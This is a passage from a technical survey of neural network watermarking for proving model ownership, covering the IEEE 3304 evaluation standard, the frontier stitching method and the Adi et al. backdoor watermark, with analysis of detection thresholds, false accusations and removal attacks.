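MPAI, short for Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit standards organisation. Its specification for evaluating neural network watermarks became IEEE 3304 when the engineering association IEEE adopted it. IEEE gives 8 November 2023 as the date of approval, and AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 3304* (2024) gives 12 February 2024 as the date of publication. The standard contains test procedures for three properties:

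- Imperceptibility: how much the mark affects the network's performance.
- Robustness: whether a detector or decoder still works after someone has modified the network.
- Computational cost: what it costs to embed, detect or decode the mark.

The tester fixes the message length beforehand, so the MPAI standard does not score capacity. It also has no test for forged keys or for whether outsiders can detect the mark.

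MPAI covers false accusations under robustness. In its *Robustness evaluation*, the tester takes M unmarked networks and makes D marked copies of each, each with a different message, which gives M × D marked networks. The tester applies the same modification to all M × (D + 1) networks, marked and unmarked, runs the detector on each, and counts false positives and false negatives. The modifications go well beyond the small change ε of the 2017 paper and include pruning up to 90 per cent of the weights, embedding two to four further marks, and training a new network on the marked network's answers.

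The tester then divides both counts by the total number of networks, which makes false positives look rare. Suppose the tester marks each of 10 networks with each of 9 messages, producing 90 marked networks. A detector that wrongly flags all 10 unmarked networks gets a false-positive ratio of 10/100, or 10 per cent, even though only those 10 could produce a false positive. The unmarked networks are the same ones the tester marks, and all were trained on the same dataset, so the test does not include a competitor's network trained on other data. A good result is therefore weak evidence of effectiveness in the 2017 sense.

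MPAI also assumes that a method performs equally well with any key. This is doubtful for black-box marks, because Le Merrer and colleagues generated several keys for their experiments and kept only those that the networks learned within a set number of training rounds.

A newer standard, IEEE 3309-2026, extends the tests to fingerprints. IEEE (2026) approved it on 26 March and published it on 24 June. It adopts MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2024), which measures the time and memory that detection takes but not the number of queries. IEEE 3309 evaluates the same three properties as IEEE 3304, so it does not cover security either.

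### Names in later lists

*BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) reintroduces capacity for watermarks read through an API. It sorts a classifier's labels into two groups, one representing 0 and the other 1, so the label returned for each key image gives one bit. A 100-bit signature therefore takes 100 queries, so increasing capacity reduces efficiency as the 2017 paper defines it.

Chen and colleagues present two of their seven requirements, credibility and integrity, as additions to earlier lists. Credibility means few false negatives, and integrity means few false alarms. Integrity is largely the same as the effectiveness requirement in the 2017 list. Credibility is not a separate requirement in that list, where an exact copy passes automatically and robustness covers modified copies.

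Like Xu and colleagues, two 2026 papers use "effectiveness" to mean successful detection of the true copy. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which covers language models for medicine, finance and law, calls a mark effective if the owner can still detect it after someone has fine-tuned the model for a new task. It calls the protection of unmarked models "reliability". *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that outline organs or tumours in medical images, defines effectiveness as a high success rate in verifying the owner's model and has no separate requirement for independent models. A test that labelled every model as marked would fully meet this definition, although it would be useless in the 2017 sense. Yu and colleagues report success rates typically above 95 per cent, but these rates do not measure how often the test would wrongly flag an independent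 developer's model.

The harmlessness requirement is stricter than loyalty because it also covers the key inputs. The paper's watermark can meet it because it changes the probabilities that the model assigns to each pixel but not the final outline. If an API returned only the outline, the owner couldn't detect the watermark either.

The table shows the closest equivalents of the 2017 names in later lists. A dash means that the list has no such requirement.

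| List | Loyalty | Efficiency (few queries) | Effectiveness (independent models fail) | Robustness | Security | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Fidelity | Efficiency, including computation | Integrity | Robustness | Security | Credibility, capacity |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2025 | Fidelity | Efficiency, meaning computation only | Integrity | Persistence | Security | Capacity, generality (works for various models and tasks) |
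| Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | Fidelity | Efficiency, meaning cheap embedding | Reliability | Effectiveness (after fine-tuning), robustness (after removal attacks) | Invisibility | Unforgeability |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | Fidelity | – | Integrity | Robustness | – | Specificity |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Harmlessness | – | – | – | Stealthiness | Effectiveness (the true copy passes) |
| MPAI, IEEE 3304 | Imperceptibility | Computational cost | False positives, under robustness | Robustness | – | – |

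## Frontier stitching measured against the five requirements

Le Merrer and colleagues designed the frontier stitching algorithm to meet their relaxed requirements and tested it on three MNIST digit classifiers. The test for the mark relies on an assumption about the outputs of unmarked models, and much of the method's value depends on whether that assumption is true.

### Building the key

Frontier stitching makes its key images with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let J(x, y) be the model's loss on it, which is higher the worse the model does. The altered image is

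x′ = x + ε sign(∇<sub>x</sub>J(x, y)).

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>J(x, y) contains one number per pixel, which indicates how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. To raise the loss, the method uses only the sign of each number, making the pixel brighter by ε if the number is positive and darker by ε if it is negative.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the gradient is 0.03, −0.4 and 0.001 and ε is 0.1, the new pixels are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The loss rises by roughly 0.1 × (0.03 + 0.4 + 0.001), or 0.043. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the changes to them all raise the loss, so many slight changes can add up to a wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered digits,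 and a stronger network misclassified 89.4 per cent.

The owner then builds and embeds the key as follows:

1. The owner alters many labelled images that the model classifies correctly, using the same ε for all of them.
2. Half of the key consists of randomly chosen altered images that the model now gets wrong. Le Merrer and colleagues call these true adversaries. They are the hard images in the key.
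3. The other half consists of altered images that the model still gets right, which the paper calls false adversaries. These are the easy images.
4. The owner records the correct label of each original image as the expected answer.
5. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives the expected answer to every image in the key.

With a key of 100 images, embedding therefore changes 50 answers and leaves the other 50 as they were. The easy images are there to limit how far the boundaries move while the model learns the hard ones. In the parcel example, the 5.3 kg weight likewise kept the boundary from moving much beyond 5.2 kg. The easy images help with loyalty but are less useful for telling models apart, since an independent model may well get them right too.

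### Deriving the threshold

How many mismatches the owner can tolerate depends on how many an unmarked model would have.

Le Merrer and colleagues use a null model, a simplified description of an unmarked model. They assume that each key image is so close to a boundary that only the two labels on either side of it are possible, and that an unmarked model gives each of them with probability 1/2. If the answers are also independent of one another, the mismatch count Z for a key of n images follows a binomial distribution:

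P(Z = z) = 2<sup>−n</sup> × n! / (z! (n − z)!).

Adding up these probabilities from z = 0 to the largest tolerated count gives the chance of falsely accusing a model that behaves like the null model. Le Merrer and colleagues want this chance to be below 5 per cent. The values near that limit are:

| Key length | Mismatches tolerated | Chance of a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or fewer | 0.021 |
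| 20 | 6 or fewer | 0.058 |
| 100 | 41 or fewer | 0.044 |
| 100 | 42 or fewer | 0.067 |

The published thresholds are 6 for a key of 20 images and 42 for a key of 100. The text describes 42 as the maximum number of tolerated errors, but tolerating that many would put the chance of a false accusation above 5 per cent. The paper's extraction algorithm (Algorithm 2) declares a match only if the number of mismatches is strictly below the threshold, so it tolerates at most 5 and 41 mismatches, which both meet the 5 per cent limit. A test implemented from the text alone will be slightly more lenient.

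Even a correct 5 per cent test is weak evidence for an accusation. If an owner checks twenty innocent services with a key of 100 images, and each behaves independently like the null model, the chance of at least one false match is about 60 per cent. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise existing schemes for vague criteria on when a mark is present, especially thresholds based on moderate probabilities. They use a limit of one in ten million in a worked example. Under the null model, that limit would allow only 24 mismatches for a key of 100 images.

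### Accuracy and cost on MNIST

The three networks came from the examples for Keras, a software library for neural networks:

- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network of fully connected layers, with 669,706 parameters and an accuracy of 98.4 per cent.
- The CNN (convolutional neural network) has 710,218 parameters and an accuracy of 99.3 per cent.
- The IRNN is a recurrent network that reads an image as a sequence of pixels. It has 199,434 parameters and an accuracy of about 99.2 per cent.

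Le Merrer and colleagues embedded keys of 20 and 100 images, normally with ε = 0.25. Marking reduced the MLP's accuracy by 0.4 per cent on average with 20 images and by 0.8 per cent with 100. The larger loss amounts to about 80 of the 10,000 test images, which is more than the 50 hard images the MLP was taught to classify correctly. For the CNN and the IRNN, key length made little difference.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, later embedded marks from eleven schemes, including frontier stitching, in much larger networks. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Frontier stitching, like almost all the other schemes, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. By this measure, it comes reasonably close to meeting the loyalty requirement, although marking changes some of a network's answers to ordinary inputs.

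These averages leave out the keys that were slow to embed, which for the IRNN meant 1,000 training rounds or more. About 30 keys per network remained. The selection is realistic because an owner can also discard slow keys, but the results don't apply when the owner can't choose which key to use. The selection may also make false accusations more likely. A key that a network learns quickly may contain hard images that the network already almost got right, and other networks may be more likely to get those right too.

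Efficiency was the easiest requirement to meet, since even 100 queries cost only a cent in 2018. Embedding the watermark also takes little computation compared with the original training, because the owner fine-tunes the model on only a few images.

Security is the one requirement that the experiments did not cover.

### False accusations

To test effectiveness, Le Merrer and colleagues used the keys made for each of the three networks to query unmarked, retrained networks of all three types, giving nine combinations. With ε = 0.25, seven combinations produced no false accusations. In the other two, which used keys made for the IRNN, the test mistook the unmarked MLP and the unmarked CNN for marked copies.

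The key's length made no significant difference to the share of mismatches, but the size of the alteration did. False accusations with IRNN keys also occurred when ε was 0.025 or 0.1, but not when it was 0.5. The weaker alterations, designed to fool the IRNN, probably did not fool the MLP and the CNN, so these networks gave the correct labels that the test expects. At 0.5, the alterations were probably strong enough to mislead them too.

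Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that the owner has to choose a high ε suited to the dataset. One practical difficulty is that the model still classifies few images correctly after such a strong alteration. Of 10,000 test images, only 294 were still easy for the CNN and 251 for the MLP. A key of 100 needs 50 easy images, so the owner of either network can make at most five keys that share none of them. If the owner reveals one key in a dispute, any other key that shares images with it becomes less secret.

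The other difficulty is the null model, which assumes that an unmarked model is equally likely to put the images on either side of a boundary. Le Merrer and colleagues justify this by saying that the images are extremely close to the boundary. But a step of 0.5 changes every pixel by half the range from black to white, and an image altered that much need not be close to any boundary. The test thus worked best in the setting where this justification is least plausible. The absence of false accusations at 0.5 is an experimental finding about three small networks, and the binomial formula does not explain it.

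### Where the null model fails

Because half of the key's images are easy, the test can wrongly identify an honest competitor's model as a copy. An independent digit classifier might get all 50 easy images right and half of the 50 hard ones. The null model fits the classifier's answers to the hard images perfectly, but the classifier has only about 25 mismatches in total. The test tolerates 41, so it identifies the classifier as a copy. If each hard image is like a separate coin toss, the classifier has less than a one in a million chance of avoiding a false accusation.

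More generally, an independent model that gets all the easy images right must get at least 42 of the 50 hard ones wrong to pass as innocent. This means that at least 84 per cent of the images that fooled the owner's model before marking must also fool the independent model. Adversarial examples often transfer between models in this way, and Le Merrer and colleagues rely on this. Adi and colleagues object in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) that the scheme depends heavily on this transfer, although nobody knows exactly when it occurs or whether a developer can reduce it.

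Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct labels to altered images, usually to make it harder to manipulate. Lukas and colleagues point out that this makes an unmarked model match more of the key, even if its developer has never had access to the owner's model. An honest developer who uses adversarial training is therefore more likely to be accused of theft. The embedding step of frontier stitching is itself a small amount of adversarial training, since it fine-tunes the model on altered images with their correct labels. The test therefore detects an ability to classify certain difficult images correctly, which a competitor can acquire honestly.

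Liu and colleagues show that a dishonest accuser can also exploit answers that good models share, but the test can give the wrong result even when nobody cheats.

Lukas and colleagues replaced the null model with measurements. They generated 100 keys of 100 items for each scheme and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then estimated the share of matches that an unmarked model exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. For frontier stitching, this threshold was 53.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 71.6 per cent on ImageNet in the least favourable setting they tried. With a key of 100 items, the owner can therefore tolerate at most 46 mismatches on CIFAR-10 and 28 on ImageNet.

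The null model's limit of 41 lies between these two values. It is stricter than necessary for CIFAR-10 and far too lenient for ImageNet, where it would lead to false accusations more than 5 per cent of the time. No single threshold suits both, and an owner cannot tell from the formula which case applies. Measuring the threshold instead requires a collection of unmarked models for the same task, and Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that having to train many such models limits the usefulness of their approach. The result also depends on which models are in the collection. If none has undergone adversarial training, the threshold does not protect a competitor whose model has from a false accusation.

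The owner could make the test fairer by using the easy images for training but not for the check. With only the 50 hard images, the limit under the null model is 18 mismatches at the 5 per cent level. The competitor in the example has about 25, so it would usually not be identified as a copy. But a thief's changes probably affect the answers to hard images first, because the model learned those last. A copy with 18 changed answers would be at the limit, whereas the full test would tolerate more than twice as many. Removing the easy images therefore improves effectiveness but reduces robustness.

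### Pruning and overwriting

Le Merrer and colleagues considered only attacks that left the model with at least 95 per cent accuracy. These were overwriting and two forms of compression, pruning and singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD approximates a layer's table of weights by a product of smaller tables that together contain fewer numbers.

For pruning, they used keys of 100 images:

| Network | Weights pruned | Average mismatches | Marks still detected | Accuracy after pruning |
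|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 50% | 0.3 | 100% | 98.4% |
| CNN | 75% | 3.6 | 100% | 98.3% |
| CNN | 85% | 34.0 | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| IRNN | 25% | 14.0 | 100% | 99.1% |
| IRNN | 50% | 59.9 | 0% | 98.7% |
| MLP | 25% | 0.4 | 100% | 95.1% |
| MLP | 50% | 0.7 | 100% | 94.7% |
| MLP | 75% | 9.6 | 100% | 91.5% |

The CNN's mark was very robust to pruning. Removing three quarters of the weights hardly affected the mark, and removing 85 per cent brought the accuracy below the limit that Le Merrer and colleagues set for a copy worth stealing. The MLP results are less informative because only one of the three MLP tests involves a copy above that limit. The MLP's accuracy was already close to the limit after 25 per cent pruning and below it after 50 per cent.

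Pruning half of the IRNN's weights removed every mark and left an accuracy of 98.7 per cent, only about half a percentage point below the original. The pruned copies had more mismatches on average than the unmarked original, which has exactly 50. Le Merrer and colleagues present this as the one exception among the pruning attacks that met their limit, but it is a serious one because a thief can prune a network without the key or any training data.

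Overwriting requires more knowledge of the method. Le Merrer and colleagues altered 1,000 MNIST test images in the same way as the key images, then fine-tuned the marked networks on them. The 1,000 images are 20 times the number of hard images in a key of 100. They measured accuracy on the other 9,000 test images.

| Network | Average mismatches | Standard deviation | Marks still detected | Accuracy after overwriting |
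|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 17.8 | 3.6 | 100% | 98.3% |
| MLP | 27.7 | 5.7 | 100% | 97.2% |
| IRNN | 37.4 | 3.9 | 88.4% | 98.9% |

The detection rates look good, but they depend on the lenient threshold. The IRNN's average is only about four mismatches below the limit of 41. All three networks remained accurate enough to be worth using after the attack, so a thief loses little by trying it.

Lukas and colleagues found further weaknesses in larger networks. They counted a mark as removed if the share of matches fell below their measured threshold and the copy lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. For frontier stitching, the outcome often depended on the dataset:

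| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring each image before the model classifies it | Removed | Survived |
| Training with a strong penalty on large weights, then fine-tuning to recover accuracy | Removed | Survived |
| Shifting the weights of each convolutional layer, then fine-tuning | Survived | Removed |
| Reconstructing a suspected trigger and training the model to ignore it | Survived | Survived |

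Blurring needs no retraining. A thief can have the server blur every image that customers send, which may remove the fine alterations in the key images. Shifting the weights was designed to attack marks stored in the weights, such as Uchida and colleagues', but it also removed this behavioural mark on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues also removed the mark on both datasets by training a new model on the marked model's answers, starting from a network pre-trained for another task.

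### Fewer false accusations, more lost marks

The table below uses the overwriting results to estimate how many modified copies a stricter threshold would miss. It assumes that the null model is correct and that mismatch counts after overwriting are roughly normally distributed, with the averages and standard deviations given above. The detection rates in the top row are the reported ones, and the rest are estimates.

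| Mismatches tolerated out of 100 | Chance of a false accusation | CNN marks detected | MLP marks detected | IRNN marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 4.4% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 34 | 0.09% | about 100% | about 88% | about 23% |
| 26 | 0.00008% | about 99% | about 41% | under 1% |

An owner who wants a false-positive rate below one in a million can allow at most 26 mismatches. At that threshold, the CNN's marks remain detectable, but most of the MLP's and nearly all of the IRNN's are lost. If "effective" means strong enough to support an accusation, the method meets the relaxed requirements for robustness and effectiveness together in only one of the three networks. These estimates are rough, but the same approximation gives 85 per cent for the IRNN at the lenient threshold, close to the reported 88 per cent.

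Under the null model, a longer key would help because an unmarked model's share of mismatches varies much less around one half by chance on 1,000 images than on 100. If overwriting always caused mismatches on 37.4 per cent of the IRNN's key, the owner would need about 360 images to detect half of the overwritten copies at a false-positive rate of one in a million. But embedding a longer key would interfere more with the network's ordinary answers, and the results for the MLP suggest that this reduces accuracy.

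Lengthening the key doesn't correct for a competitor's systematic tendency to get the images right. The independent classifier that gets all the easy images and half of the hard ones right has mismatches on about a quarter of the key, whether the key has 100 images or 10,000. With 100 images, even the one-in-a-million test would produce a false accusation about two thirds of the time. With more images, the test allows a larger share of mismatches at the same nominal error rate, so a false accusation becomes almost certain. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that answers on the key are like coin tosses, so it can be far off for a real competitor.

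### Keys with wrong or random labels

Later work by some of the same researchers moved away from this kind of key. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, note that queries crafted for one model offer no guarantee once someone modifies it, so they fingerprinted models with unaltered images instead. They tested more than 1,000 networks, made up of 35 ImageNet models and their variants. The variants' outputs were mostly closer to those of their own original than to those of other models, though some models were confused with others.

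Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, use images that the owner's model gets wrong, and treat its wrong answers as the expected ones. Good models agree on correct answers, whereas their mistakes are more distinctive. Let α be the accuracy of the owner's model, α′ that of an independent suspect model, and δ the share of all inputs on which their answers differ. On an input that the owner's model gets wrong, the chance that the suspect gives a different answer is at least

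(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

For example, suppose the owner's model is right 95 per cent of the time and the suspect 96 per cent, and they disagree on 6 per cent of inputs. The suspect is wrong on only 4 per cent of inputs, so disagreements where the owner's model is right can account for at most 4 of the 6 percentage points. At least 2 points must therefore come from the 5 per cent of inputs that the owner's model gets wrong, so the models disagree on at least 40 per cent of those. The suspect has about a 54 per cent chance of matching the owner's model on ten random inputs, but at most a 0.6 per cent chance of matching it on ten randomly chosen inputs that the owner's model gets wrong.

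This simple method performed about as well as much more complicated fingerprints on two existing benchmarks. Godinot and colleagues set the threshold for any fingerprint by having the owner compare the suspect with a pool of unrelated models. They note that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, gives no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. Frontier stitching has such a guarantee only for suspects that behave like the null model, so an owner who uses it also needs such a pool.

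Another solution is to draw the expected labels at random, as Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) do in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* for classifiers that represent each class by a very long vector. If the owner draws each label uniformly from C classes, independently of the suspect model, the chance of a match is exactly 1/C for each query. This is true even if the suspect gives the same label to every strange image, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw.

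Poursiami and colleagues checked the resulting binomial test with 36,000 trials on each of four datasets, using unmarked models and models marked with other keys. On MNIST, a model must match at least 14 of a key's 50 images to keep the false-positive rate below one in a thousand. The calculated rate at that threshold is 0.029 per cent, and the measured rate was 0.014 per cent, or about five false positives. Frontier stitching cannot use this calculation, which assumes that the owner draws the labels at random. It uses the correct labels, and a more accurate competing model will tend to match more of them.

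## Random-label triggers committed in advance

Random labels give a reliable false-positive rate only if the owner drew them before seeing the suspect model's answers. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al.) combines random labels with published commitments, so that an owner can later prove when the key was made.

"Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength" treats the watermark as a backdoor, which is a set of inputs for which someone has deliberately trained a model to give wrong answers. Backdoors are usually a security problem, because a model with one can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave on inputs that only the attacker knows. They are possible because large networks have far more parameters than their tasks require. The title refers to using this weakness to the owner's advantage.

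### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

The scheme consists of three algorithms:

1. KeyGen chooses a set of trigger inputs and a wrong label for each. It then makes a separate commitment to every input and every label. The inputs, the labels and the random strings used in the commitments form the secret marking key. The commitments form the verification key, which the owner publishes.
2. Mark trains the model to give the chosen labels to the triggers while staying accurate on everything else.
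3. Verify takes both keys and the suspect model. It accepts the claim if the chosen labels really are wrong, the marking key fits the published commitments, and the suspect model gives the chosen labels for all but a share ε of the triggers.

To commit to the label "automobile", for example, the owner can attach a long random string to it and apply a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The owner publishes the code and later reveals the label and the string, so that anyone can recompute the code and compare. The owner can't switch to another label in the meantime, because finding a different label and string with the same code is infeasible. The random string keeps the label secret until the owner reveals it. Without the string, anyone could hash all ten possible labels and see which one produces the published code.

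Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish the commitments before anyone runs Verify, and suggest a timestamped public record such as a blockchain. In a real dispute, this deadline would be too late, because an accuser could commit to answers that a competitor's service has already given. The accuser has to publish the commitment before they are first able to query the suspect model.

The check for wrong labels excludes keys made of ordinary images with correct labels, because every good model would match those labels. A frontier stitching key would fail this check, since its expected answers are the correct labels. An abstract image has no correct label, so any label counts as wrong.

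### Four security properties

Adi and colleagues define one property as a comparison and three as games. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning.

- **Functionality-preserving:** The owner marks a model. The marked and unmarked versions must be about equally accurate on inputs that have a correct answer.
- **Unremovability:** The attacker knows the method, receives the marked model and the published commitments, and can look up correct labels. The attacker wins by producing a model that is about as accurate as the original but fails Verify with the owner's key.
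- **Unforgeability:** The attacker receives the same things and wins by producing a model and a marking key that Verify accepts together with the owner's commitments. A winner could pass off the owner's commitments as their own.
- **Non-trivial ownership:** The attacker has to commit to a key before the owner trains and marks a model. The attacker wins if Verify accepts that key for the owner's model.

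The first property is the relaxed form of loyalty, which compares accuracy instead of individual answers. Unremovability corresponds to robustness but covers every sufficiently fast attack, not just those that make small changes to the parameters.

Unforgeability and non-trivial ownership are new requirements. Effectiveness requires that an honest owner's key not match any unrelated model it might be tested on, and non-trivial ownership applies a similar requirement to all the keys that a cheat might prepare.

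None of the four requirements corresponds to the 2017 requirements of efficiency and security. The definition of unremovability explicitly allows the attacker to know that the model is watermarked. An owner who publishes commitments for a named model in effect announces that it is watermarked.

### The proof and its main assumption

Adi and colleagues prove that the scheme has all four properties if secure commitments and "strong backdoors" exist. A backdooring method is strong if two randomly generated trigger sets almost never overlap and the backdoors are persistent. Persistence means, roughly, that any method for removing the backdoor could produce an equally accurate model from any other starting model in the same time, so a thief would save no time by starting from the stolen model.

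The proof of unremovability works by contradiction. Suppose that training a good model takes at least a month and that an attacker can remove the mark in an hour.

1. Replace the owner's published commitments, one at a time, with commitments to unrelated triggers. The attacker can't tell the difference, so the attack still works. The commitments therefore did not help the attacker.
2. By persistence, the same attack would turn even a useless model into a good one within an hour.
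3. This contradicts the assumption that training a good model takes at least a month.

The proof relies mainly on the assumption of persistence, which comes close to assuming that the mark is robust. It does not establish that neural networks can contain such backdoors, so the case for robustness depends on experiments. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* later detected only 20 per cent of this scheme's marks after fine-tuning.

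The definition also has to exclude attackers who can train an equally good model from scratch. Such an attacker can discard the stolen model and submit an accurate, unmarked one. If that counted as removing the watermark, no scheme could be unremovable. Adi and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's computing time to much less than training takes. They mention limiting access to correct labels as an alternative, but limiting time fits better with commitments, which are also secure only against attackers with limited time. Because of this limit, the theorem doesn't cover a thief who uses the stolen model to halve the computing time of training.

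Unforgeability is simpler to prove than non-trivial ownership, since a forger would have to open the owner's commitments to different values. The proof of non-trivial ownership covers two kinds of trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary image with a wrong label, an unmarked model outputs that label only by mistake, which is rare. If the image is outside the model's domain, the proof assumes that an unmarked model gives each label equally often.

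Choi and colleagues found that this last assumption can be badly wrong. They fed 10 million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, which put 99.6 per cent of them into one class and none into five of the ten classes. This does not affect an honest owner who draws the labels at random, but the proof no longer rules out a false claim by an accuser who commits to the network's most common label for every trigger.

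### Accuracy with 100 abstract images

For their experiments, Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images as triggers and drew a random label for each. They embedded this key in ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, either by including the triggers from the start of training or by adding them to a network that had already finished training. In both cases, they added two triggers to each batch of training images. With 100 ordinary images per batch, each trigger appears about ten times as often as each ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

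CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The results were:

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Expected answers to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
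| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

The watermark made little difference to accuracy. When Choi and colleagues reproduced the scheme, accuracy fell slightly more, from 92.1 to 91.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 69.2 to 68.5 per cent on CIFAR-100.

These results show that a model can learn new labels for examples unlike its normal inputs without a significant change in performance. Le Merrer and colleagues had warned that teaching a model new labels for arbitrary examples would significantly alter its performance, and their warning is better founded for ordinary images. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, a CIFAR-10 network learned wrong labels for 250 rotated images from a single class. Its accuracy fell from 93.8 to 82.5 per cent when all the images had the same wrong label, and to 91.6 per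 cent when the labels were random. The model gives each image only one label, so if an image already has a correct label, a different watermark label requires the model to classify it wrongly.

### Fine-tuning and reuse

Adi and colleagues then tried to remove the marks with four kinds of fine-tuning:

- updating only the last layer
- updating all layers
- replacing the last layer with random weights and training only that layer
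- replacing the last layer with random weights and training the whole network

The attacker had as many training examples and rounds of training as the owner. This is more than the attacker has in the theorem, which excludes anyone with the resources to train from scratch.

Networks trained from scratch with the mark gave roughly as many expected answers after each fine-tuning attack as before. A mark added after training was weaker, especially on CIFAR-100, where the fourth attack removed much of it. An owner who wants the stronger mark therefore has to prepare the key before the expensive training run. This makes it hard to give each customer a separately marked copy of a finished model.

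If a thief adds a second mark to a stolen network, fine-tuning can help show which mark came first. Adi and colleagues embedded another 100 trigger images in networks that had been trained from scratch with a mark, then fine-tuned the networks. The original mark survived, while the new one faded considerably. A judge with access to the copy's parameters could run the same test.

Adi and colleagues also adapted marked networks to new tasks. After further training on STL-10, another set of labelled photographs, a network first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave 72 per cent of the expected answers, and one first trained on CIFAR-100 gave 62 per cent. A network that moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 gave only 24 per cent. For these checks, they put back the network's original output layer, which they had kept. An owner with only API access can't do this, so the results show that traces of the mark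 remain in the parameters, but not that a remote check would find them.

### Evidence per query

A matching answer is stronger evidence when an independent model is less likely to give it. Suppose an owner sends 20 queries and allows up to five mismatches. An independent model that matches each expected answer half of the time, as in frontier stitching's null model, has about a 2 per cent chance of passing. That chance falls to about one in 100 billion if the model matches one time in ten, as with random labels from ten classes.

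The same result can be expressed as the odds that the suspect is a copy. Suppose a thief's modified copy still gives 90 per cent of the expected answers. If an independent model matches half of the time, each match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each mismatch divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so fifteen matches and five mismatches roughly double the odds. With random labels from ten classes, an independent model matches only a tenth of the time, so each match multiplies the odds by nine and each mismatch divides them by nine. The same 20 answers then multiply the odds by 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion.

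Random labels therefore let the owner tolerate many more mismatches. With a key of 100 images and a false-positive rate below one in a million, the limit is 26 mismatches under the frontier stitching model but 72 with random labels from ten classes. To escape detection with random labels, a thief has to make the model mismatch at least 73 of the 100 labels.

Having more classes also reduces the number of matches needed. To keep the false-positive rate below one in a thousand, Poursiami and colleagues require 18 matches out of 50 with six classes, 14 with ten and 8 with 26.

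Verify does not fully use this. It allows mismatches on up to a share ε of the key, where ε is also the error rate allowed on the model's normal task. If the owner sets ε to the marked network's own error rate, Verify allows 6 mismatches out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. Both networks adapted to STL-10 would fail, although 72 matches out of 100 is overwhelming evidence when about 10 would be expected by chance. A threshold based on the probability of a false match would be better.

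### How long the key has to be

Adi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to work out the minimum key length. If m independent trials each succeed with probability p, the chance that the share of successes exceeds p by at least d is at most e<sup>−2md²</sup>.

Here, each trial is a trigger, and success means that an unrelated model gives the expected label. With C classes, p = 1/C. To pass, the model has to match a share 1 − ε of the key, so

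d = 1 − ε − 1/C.

If the owner wants a false match to have a probability of at most 2<sup>−n</sup>, then e<sup>−2md²</sup> must be no larger than 2<sup>−n</sup>, which gives

m ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/C)²).

For n = 40, the limit is about one in a trillion. With ten classes and errors tolerated on 10 per cent of the triggers, d is 0.8 and m must be at least 27.7/1.28 = 21.7, so the owner needs 22 triggers.

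The formula printed in the paper is different. In the notation used here, it reads

m > n ln 2 / (1/C + ε − 1).

The formula's denominator is negative whenever ε + 1/C is below 1. In the example, the key must have more than −35 triggers, which is true of any key. Reversing the sign doesn't fully correct the formula, because it also omits the factor of 2 and the square in Hoeffding's inequality. For two classes and the same ε, the formula with the sign reversed gives 70 triggers, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 87.

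The error does not affect the experiments, which used 100 triggers. Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the number of triggers needed. In the ten-class example, 15 triggers with at most one mismatch would be enough by an exact binomial calculation.

### Why verification uses up the key

To run Verify, the owner has to hand over the marking key, and anyone who has the key can train the mark out of a stolen copy. Adi and colleagues call such a scheme privately verifiable, meaning that it works if whoever checks the claim is honest and keeps the key secret. They consider this acceptable when there is a trustworthy judge. But if the judge tests the suspect's model through its API, the suspect also receives the trigger images, although it may not recognise them among its customers' queries.

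One remedy is to embed several keys and reveal a different one in each dispute. This limits the number of disputes, because embedding too many triggers reduces the model's accuracy.

The other remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that the suspect model gives the committed labels to the committed images, while keeping both secret. The owner could repeat the proof for anyone, which would make the scheme publicly verifiable.

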